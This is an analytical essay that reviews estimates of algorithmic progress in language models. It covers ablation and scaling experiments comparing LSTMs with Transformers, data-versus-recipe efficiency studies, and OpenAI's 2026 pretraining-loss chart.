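| Scher (December 2025) | Combined score, least compute at each level | Partly included | 16 to 60; own guess 20 | 2–200 (80% interval for the guess) |
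| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI (2026) | All the evidence | Included | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |

The ranges overlap, and nearly all of them rule out that methods have stopped improving. But they cannot distinguish a twofold gain each year from a tenfold one. Over five years, those rates would compound to 32-fold and 100,000-fold gains.

Closer agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) observes that the eight-month halving time matches two other figures, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold based on the falling prices developers charge for using their models. But methods that make a model cheaper to run, and so lower those prices, don't necessarily make it cheaper to train. The estimates also cover different periods, and an average over 2012–2023 could be right for those years but too low for the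 years since reasoning models appeared.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Much of the gap between the threefold and 60-fold estimates exists because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Forecasting the best future models requires knowing how much new methods will add at the largest compute budgets, for capabilities no model has reached yet.

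Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. A developer who is behind knows the goal is achievable, can often read about the methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from while using about 3% of the training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like algorithmic progress. The developer of the world's best model has no better model to distill. As Ho's essay points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't help a laboratory reach higher capabilities with its largest budget.

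In Mertens and colleagues' data, the rate of catch-up depends heavily on which developers are included. By January 2023, one model had scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for guessing. By March 2025, when the data end, the compute needed for that score had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it had fallen about 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

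The *Rosetta Stone* estimates suggest that better methods and data have contributed less at the frontier. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score has risen by about 0.55 a year. With training compute held constant, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would take three and a half years to match the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, if its methods and data kept improving scores by 0.3 a year.

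## An experiment that retrained old and new architectures

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute by training old and new designs on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in 2025 to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. A later revision of the MIT paper halved its own total.

### Changing one component at a time

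The team began with ablations, experiments that measure what one component contributes to a model. They started with a Transformer that had 3.6 million parameters and most of the refinements that developers adopted after 2017. For each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate and trained the model on 20 tokens per parameter. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

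| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step | After attention | Before attention | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Marking of word order | Sine and cosine values | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

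Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two words reflects the distance between them. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The gap between the two optimisers depends on the batch size. SGD performed very badly with batches above 128 sequences, and the gap shrank to 1.67 only with a batch of 64 and specially chosen settings.

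All of these gains are less than twofold. The team also noticed that papers proposing an improvement usually report a larger gain than later papers that test it.

Analysts normally assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components of a modern one at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the early one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

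Their explanation is that components suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who swapped parts one at a time would overestimate each part's contribution.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. Both measured gains come from lines fitted to many training runs. When the team used individual training curves instead, the modern Transformer's advantage was 2.7 over the early one and 5.9 over the LSTM. The first figure is fairly close to the predicted 3.55, but the second is even further below the predicted 21.7 than the fitted gain was.

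Some changes were too hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other papers. These were factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product of these factors and 7.9 is about 76, so the 22,000-fold estimate is still nearly 300 times larger.

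### Training at several sizes

In the second set of experiments, the team looked for the missing gain at larger scales by training the LSTM, the early-style Transformer and the modern one at eight widths each. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. The team trained all of them on web pages in sequences of 128 tokens and gave each architecture the same amount of learning-rate tuning. The LSTM's settings came mostly from the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues. Because there was plenty of text, the team turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network to prevent memorisation. This lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

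The researchers subtracted the irreducible loss and fitted a power law to the best runs of each architecture. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a modern Transformer about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower target loss, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's fitted line was steeper, so its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

The two Transformers had nearly identical scaling exponents. Five years of refinements to activation functions, normalisation and position encoding had lowered the scaling line slightly without making it steeper. The gap between SGD and AdamW also stayed roughly constant across sizes.

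Earlier evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between Transformers and models combining the two in translation, though that study measured loss against data, as Hestness and colleagues had done.

### From small models to the compute of 2023

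The team then extended the fitted lines to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for frontier compute in 2023. At that budget, an early Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Correcting the model size multiplies that gain by 3.7. Mixture of experts and the refinements from the ablations together multiply it by about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times.

On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for about 72% of this total and the corrected model size for another 16%. If this is right, the steady progress in the published record came mostly from two changes whose value rose as developers bought more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point using figures from the paper's first version. In those figures, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold at the frontier, where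 compute was growing, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, and almost all of the smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers.

The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better datasets and tokenizers, at the factors of 3 and 1.6 above, would close most of the gap, but close agreement would not prove much because the estimate is very uncertain. The accounting also uses a generic LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, so it leaves out improvements to recurrent networks before 2017.

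### The choice of baseline

The experiment also shows how much a yearly rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern Transformer with mixture of experts every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the efficiency gain stays twofold, so its growth rate is zero.

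The 63% can be roughly reconstructed from the other figures. Without mixture of experts, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 7.9-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 1,700-fold at 2023 compute, which is about seven powers of ten higher. The gain therefore grows about 2.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper assumes that frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so the gain should grow about 60% a year.

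In the example, next year's model would need as much compute as this year's to reach the same performance, because both use the same method. A forecaster who reads "63% a year" might assume it would need 39% less.

It is less clear that the estimate by Ho and colleagues counts growth in compute as progress in this way. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that their data include many post-2018 models, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical fit should have shown no progress. But the commenter concedes that compute and date are strongly correlated in the data.

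The zero depends on assuming that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later papers with higher estimates, one of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold one would raise the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 12,000. It would also mean that the imaginary developer's models gained on dense Transformers every year. Gundlach and colleagues reply in their revised paper that these better recipes for scaling the number of experts came after the period they study.

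### How firm the extrapolation is

Anson Ho, who led the statistical study, reviewed the experiment in an essay for Epoch AI. He thinks it considerably strengthens the case that scale explains much of the measured progress, but he calls the extrapolation "heroic". The team's runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the lines have to extend over five powers of ten. Hans Gundlach told him the project was short of compute.

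The LSTM's line is weak because the team fitted it only to runs of 10^16 FLOP or more, which span less than one power of ten in compute. Even the widened gap at small scale probably involves some extrapolation. In the first version, the gap was 26-fold at the harder target. Ho says a Transformer reached that target with about 3×10^16 FLOP, so an LSTM would have needed about 8×10^17, far more than any LSTM in the experiment used.

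The change between versions is a good measure of how sensitive the result is.

| Gain over the LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer, loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Modern Transformer, harder target | 26 | 29 |
| Early Transformer, 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All changes, 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Implied growth in the gain per tenfold compute | 2.4 | 2.1 |

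The revision raised both of the small-scale gains but halved the total, because the gap now widens slightly more slowly. The change in exponents is tiny. The team's Transformer had an exponent of about 0.094, and the revised figures imply about 0.071 for the LSTM. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.066, the modern Transformer's gain at 2023 compute would be about 8,200 instead of 1,700. If it were 0.076, the gain would be about 380. Over the tenfold range that the LSTM data cover, a difference of 0.005 in the exponent changes the final loss by only about 0.03.

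Tuning could easily produce an error of that size. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. They used one layer at every size because a two-layer LSTM did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. One layer is sensible at 10 million parameters, but nobody would have built a one-layer LSTM with 10^22 FLOP. Google's GNMT had eight layers in its encoder alone.

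The short sequences could bias the result the other way. A sequence of 128 tokens has none of the late positions where Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weakest, so the Transformer's gain may be larger on long documents than in this experiment.

Outside evidence from 2018 translation results fits the extrapolation badly. The first version of the paper estimates the Transformer's gain at about 91-fold at 2017 levels of compute, but the recurrent model RNMT+ matched the large Transformer with at most twice the chip-hours. Both results can be true, because RNMT+ used attention to read the source sentence and translation involves short texts. If so, the very large gain applies only to a plain LSTM without attention, which was no longer the best recurrent design by 2017.

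It also does not apply to recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute.

The evidence that the Transformer's gain over a plain LSTM grows with compute seems fairly good, since the gap widened in a controlled comparison and a separate study of speech found the same pattern. The figure of 352 could be several times too high or too low.

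### Which innovations need compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already sorted innovations by whether they need scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large compute budgets, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until the budget is large.

They first estimated gains from published results. Among the compute-dependent changes, the Transformer had an estimated gain of 20 to 50, and mixture of experts 7 to 11. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which are compute-independent, had gains of about 1.7 each. These estimates are rough. For example, the upper figure for the Transformer comes from comparing a single Transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks. Still, as in the MIT experiment, the largest gains came from changes that need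 compute.

They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time to a simple baseline.

| Change | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
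| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In sparse attention, each position attends to only some of the earlier ones. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention in an order that moves less data around the chip. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on FLOP doesn't capture the speedup.

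Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their classification, but the evidence is weak. The gains from rotary encoding and layer normalisation shrank as the model grew, although compute-independent gains should stay about the same. The two compute-dependent changes went from harmful to roughly neutral, and the experiment stopped before either could show a benefit. The results are also inconsistent, because both changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above 1. The experiment used only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it is hard to tell a trend from noise.

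In the same experiment, the separate gains came close to multiplying. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model, where the product of their separate gains is 3.65. In the larger model, the combined gain was 1.80 and the product was 1.92. The shortfall is about 5%, far less than the MIT team found. One possible reason is that the Chicago team added parts to an old design, while the MIT team removed parts from a modern one whose components developers had already adjusted to work together.

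### Spotting a breakthrough early

The Transformer's advantage was visible even at the smallest scale. At a loss of 5.3, the early-style Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33), about three times the largest gain in the ablations. A researcher with one small experiment could have identified the Transformer as unusually important, but would have had no reason to expect a gain in the hundreds, because they couldn't estimate how the gain changes with scale from a single measurement.

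Other innovations show no benefit in small tests. Switching to the Chinchilla rule gains nothing at 10^19 FLOP. Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller Chicago model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other algorithms may also reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale.

Small tests also give false positives. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers at four model sizes. The best newer ones trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and the ranking of two optimisers could flip during training. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

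A forecaster should therefore ask how a candidate's gain changes with compute before asking how large it is. The runs need not use much compute. By the 6·N·D rule, the largest Transformer in the MIT experiment took about 2×10^17 FLOP, which one H100 at 30% utilisation could perform in about 11 minutes. A gain that roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute should be easy to notice across three or four powers of ten, even if its exact exponent remains uncertain. Most of the effort goes into tuning both designs properly at every size.

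Researchers disagree about how much compute a laboratory needs for this. Henry Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, argues in an essay for Epoch AI that access to large-scale compute is a major research advantage, because the most valuable ideas may look useless without it. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right, since experiments of that size may be enough to reveal a steeper line, but most academic groups still can't run them.

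Forethought adds that scale-dependent innovations get easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly overlook it. Small gains are easier to miss because a better-tuned baseline can hide them. On this view, forecasters should expect researchers to find large architectural gains during or soon after rapid growth in compute, and to find fewer if that growth stops.

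## An experiment that separated data from model design

The MIT team trained all its models on the same text, so it could not measure the contribution of better training data. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment that varied data and model design separately. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data increased training efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

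### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and training settings. The oldest recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2 and the newest was OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a much larger crawl of the web with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

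Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokenizer and context length throughout. At each budget they varied the model size to find the best split of compute between parameters and training text. Even the largest budget is tiny by current standards, since one H100 at 30% utilisation would use it up in about nine hours.

### Why loss could not be the yardstick

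Some text is easier to predict than other text. A model trained and tested on weather reports would have a very low loss but be of little use for other tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study of data selection, also notes that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. Testing every model on one fixed text doesn't solve the problem, because the test favours the model whose training data most resembles that text.

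Patel and Han therefore used loss only to choose the best model size within each combination, where all the candidates were trained on the same data. To compare combinations, they used the average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then plotted score against compute. They took the score that the older method reached at a given compute budget and used the curves to find the smallest budget at which the newer method reached it. The compute-equivalent gain is the older method's budget divided by the newer method's. For example, if a model needs 10^19 FLOP to reach some score with the 2019 data and 8.3×10^17 with the 2025 data, the gain is 12-fold. They trained at least three copies of each model for these curves because benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

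### Gains that do not multiply

Averaged over six years, the gain was 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from recipes. When Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, with a one-standard-deviation interval of 1.49 to 1.65.

The joint figure compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, which is surprisingly low given that the separate gains from data (12.0-fold) and the recipe (3.7-fold) multiply to 44-fold. If all three figures use the same baseline, a developer who already had the 2025 data would have gained only about 1.25-fold by also adopting the 2025 recipe.

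Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They took the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16×10^18 FLOP and fitted

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

This sum explained 88% of the variance, so recipes did not generally need a particular dataset to help. This is compatible with the low joint gain, because the formula adds benchmark points, and a point can correspond to more compute on one part of the curve than on another. But the evidence for independence is weaker than it looks. Each combination had only one training run, so the other 12% mixes noise with real interactions. Recipes probably account for the smaller part of the 88%, so the interactions could be large compared with the recipes' effect.

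### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was making larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow the run until it is impractical. Much model research aims to remove these obstacles. An old recipe still works at 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of a change that prevents a failure at 10^25 FLOP. It also doesn't measure the benefit of methods that help with long texts or make a finished model cheaper to run.

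Tuning is another weakness. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the peak learning rate, which they tested at five combinations of model size and text length and then extended by formula. For OLMo-2 they used Ai2's published settings for small models. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. The data results may be fragile too, because *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that small changes to the training settings can reverse a conclusion about which dataset is better. The usual practice of training on every dataset with identical settings causes the problem, and Patel and Han's learning-rate formula varied by recipe but not by dataset.

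The choice of benchmark also affects what counts as progress. Models trained on The Pile, which mixes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and other sources, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because The Pile's variety helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the two datasets differently. Similarly, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss when both were trained on the same data.

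The NanoGPT speedrun, a separate competition, shows how much design can contribute when the data stay fixed. Participants try to train a small GPT-2 model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. That is a 19-fold gain in under two years, far more than the 3.7-fold gain from recipes. However, the speedrun measures time rather than FLOP, so its gain includes software changes that only keep the chips busier.

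### Millidge's argument about data

Beren Millidge had proposed this kind of experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He suggested training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data, at a fixed budget, and said he would bet heavily that the data would matter more. He also argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic".

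His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's larger dataset and especially to that data's closer match to the tasks on which people test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. He also points to spending on training data, noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

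Millidge says that he is relying on experience and offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, because a larger dataset also means more training compute for a model of the same size. Patel and Han's result supports only part of his claim. Most of their datasets are selections from the same public web crawl, and they did not test the synthetic text and material written by paid experts that he emphasises.

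The Apple study supports his point about tests. It selected web pages that resembled the questions in ten standard benchmarks. Training on those pages took 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered data to reach the same average score on those benchmarks. The gain ranged from 1.8-fold on a test of pronouns to 10.4-fold on easy science questions. But on 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on these pages scored 44.2, while a model trained on an existing general-purpose selection scored 46.3. Some of the apparent efficiency gain is therefore a shift in what the model is good at.

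Millidge's argument works less well for estimates based on loss. The threefold yearly rate from 2024 comes from loss on fixed test sets such as Wikipedia articles, and synthetic exam questions do little to help a model predict those. In a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's post, a co-author of the MIT paper disagreed that better data explained all the progress their accounting had left unexplained. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks better data probably account for most of the gains but is not convinced that the numbers add up. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

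### The cost of matching GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts the improvements more finely in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He has five categories:

- changes to the learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers
- methods that make long contexts practical
- optimisations for particular hardware
- better data
- changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as reasoning and the ability to handle images

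He guesses that the learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. His figure combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements the MIT team tested, and 2 for everything the team didn't test. A commenter objected that recent models use dozens of untested innovations, and that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a twofold improvement by itself.

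Byrnes also argues that hardware optimisations can bring only limited gains, because no chip can exceed full utilisation. Engineers work on these optimisations mainly to stop utilisation from falling as clusters grow. Someone who counts that work as algorithmic progress and also counts the extra chips is counting the same gain twice.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy said he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The table compares Byrnes's breakdown of this 600-fold cost reduction with the measured figures.

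| Source of the gain | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Per year | Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | Not included | – |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Learning algorithm or recipe | 5 | 1.26 | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | 2.5 | 1.14 | Not included | – |

The yearly figures for the learning algorithm are very close, but this is weak confirmation because Byrnes chose four plausible numbers that multiply to 600, and other sets of numbers would have fitted equally well.

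Later nanochat runs give a more direct measurement. The project's *Leaderboard* shows training time falling from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in March 2026, mainly because Karpathy switched to a dataset called ClimbMix. He had already tried three other datasets, and all had made the results worse. Days later, changes found by an autonomous AI research program cut the time to 1.80 hours. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

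The leaderboard also shows how noisy benchmarks are. When Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version seven times with identical settings, the average score beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs did not.

Separating data from design is even harder when comparing finished models. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. The published scores are not enough to settle the disagreement.

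### Whether larger models need curated data

Patel and Han suggest that data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its text carefully. A large model can learn from good text even when poor text is mixed in. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on many times.

The Apple study found this pattern in more than 500 models. Keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and the researchers project that keeping 30% would work best at 10^23. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested an unfiltered web crawl. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text was the worst of six datasets at low compute. It was the best at high compute, but only for models with at least about 330 million parameters that read the text many times. Large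 models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

However, frontier developers are probably still far from the point where filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues project that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become better training data than a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training runs they know of. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck. Their projection is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Extending the Apple study's formula in the same way implies that developers should keep all the text at only about 4×10^25 FLOP, though that study started from a crawl that others had already cleaned and enlarged with synthetic text.

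The amount of data has the opposite effect. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 58 billion, so the model would have to train on OpenWebText more than six times. The advantage of 2025 data over 2019 data could therefore grow with scale even if careful filtering became less valuable. The gain from recipes could also grow, since some innovations work better with more compute. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore applies to small models and may be quite different at the frontier.

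### Progress without a new architecture

GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both Transformers, so the experiment's 15-fold efficiency gain came without a new architecture. A forecaster who used the joint rate of 1.57 for model design alone would expect a gain of about 9.5-fold over five years, while the rate for recipes alone gives about 2.9-fold. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely a successor to the Transformer is.

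Data and design also depend on different things, so a rate that combines them could change even if architecture research did not. Patel and Han describe better filtering of the public web as consuming a finite stock. If that stock ran out and synthetic data proved a poor substitute, the combined rate would fall even if researchers kept inventing new designs as fast as before. The rate could also rise. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by training on different selections of data and comparing the results.

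## The sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Patel and Han could separate the effect of data from that of model design because they trained every model themselves. Outsiders can't do that with the largest models, and until late 2026 they couldn't see how the pretraining loss of those models had changed. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. The loss had fallen slowly for over three years and then, from early 2026, fell about seven times as fast.

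### What OpenAI measured

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a file takes less space when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it. The paper proposes loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

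OpenAI tested its base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, describes the same kind of test for GPT-4.5, with the code kept out of the training data. Questions from public benchmarks often appear in training data taken from the internet, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Private code is less likely to have leaked into the training data, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the code.

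GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a perfect compressor built on it would need about 1.3 bits per token. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to a probability of about 42%. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and Mowshowitz reads GPT-5.5's as similar to GPT-4.5's. He thinks improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and he sees a huge drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

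Part of the earlier flatness reflects OpenAI's choice of products, because o1 and o3 added points to the chart without lowering the line.

### A break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the chart, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with less than 0.09 from 2022 to the break.

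METR now puts the factor of seven at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Fitting the trend means estimating a starting level, two slopes and a break date from the only 13 models on OpenAI's chart. When Epoch AI tested capability scores for acceleration, it checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve performed best. Analysts could easily do the same with OpenAI's chart, but they can't test how well the two lines predict later losses until more models appear.

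A loss that falls seven times as fast also doesn't mean that algorithmic progress is seven times as fast. To convert the fall into an equivalent increase in compute, an analyst needs the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code and the scaling exponent, neither of which is public. The table shows how much compute would produce a fall from 0.90 to 0.78 with unchanged methods, assuming an exponent of 0.08.

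| Irreducible loss (invented) | Reducible loss, before and after | Increase in compute required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.58 | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.38 | 31-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.18 | 590-fold |

### Possible causes

More compute, better methods and different data would all lower the loss, and the chart does not show which of them did. A new architecture is one possible cause, but OpenAI has published nothing with the chart that favors that explanation over the others.

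The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. He also raises a concern about tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with −ln p adding up to 720 for both, but one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The losses per token are then 0.72 and 0.90. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and a larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they should beside GPT-4, and the trend before 2026 looks too flat. That would exaggerate the break, but it would not explain the fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Reporting loss per character would remove this doubt.

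Extra compute could explain much of the fall. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and put its unused compute into a few successively larger runs. If frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, a laboratory whose training compute had not grown for two years could increase it 25-fold just by returning to the trend. With the exponent assumed above, that increase would account for nearly all of the fall if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and a little over half if it is 0.6.

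GPT-4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was a larger model with a lower loss and OpenAI released it in the middle of those two years. OpenAI then chose to build GPT-5 with less training compute, so the delay may have been partly a decision about products and costs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would still love to see the chart with training FLOP in place of dates. That chart would be the most useful evidence. Compute explains the fall if the 2026 models lie on the same scaling line as the older ones, but if they lie below it, methods or data must have improved.

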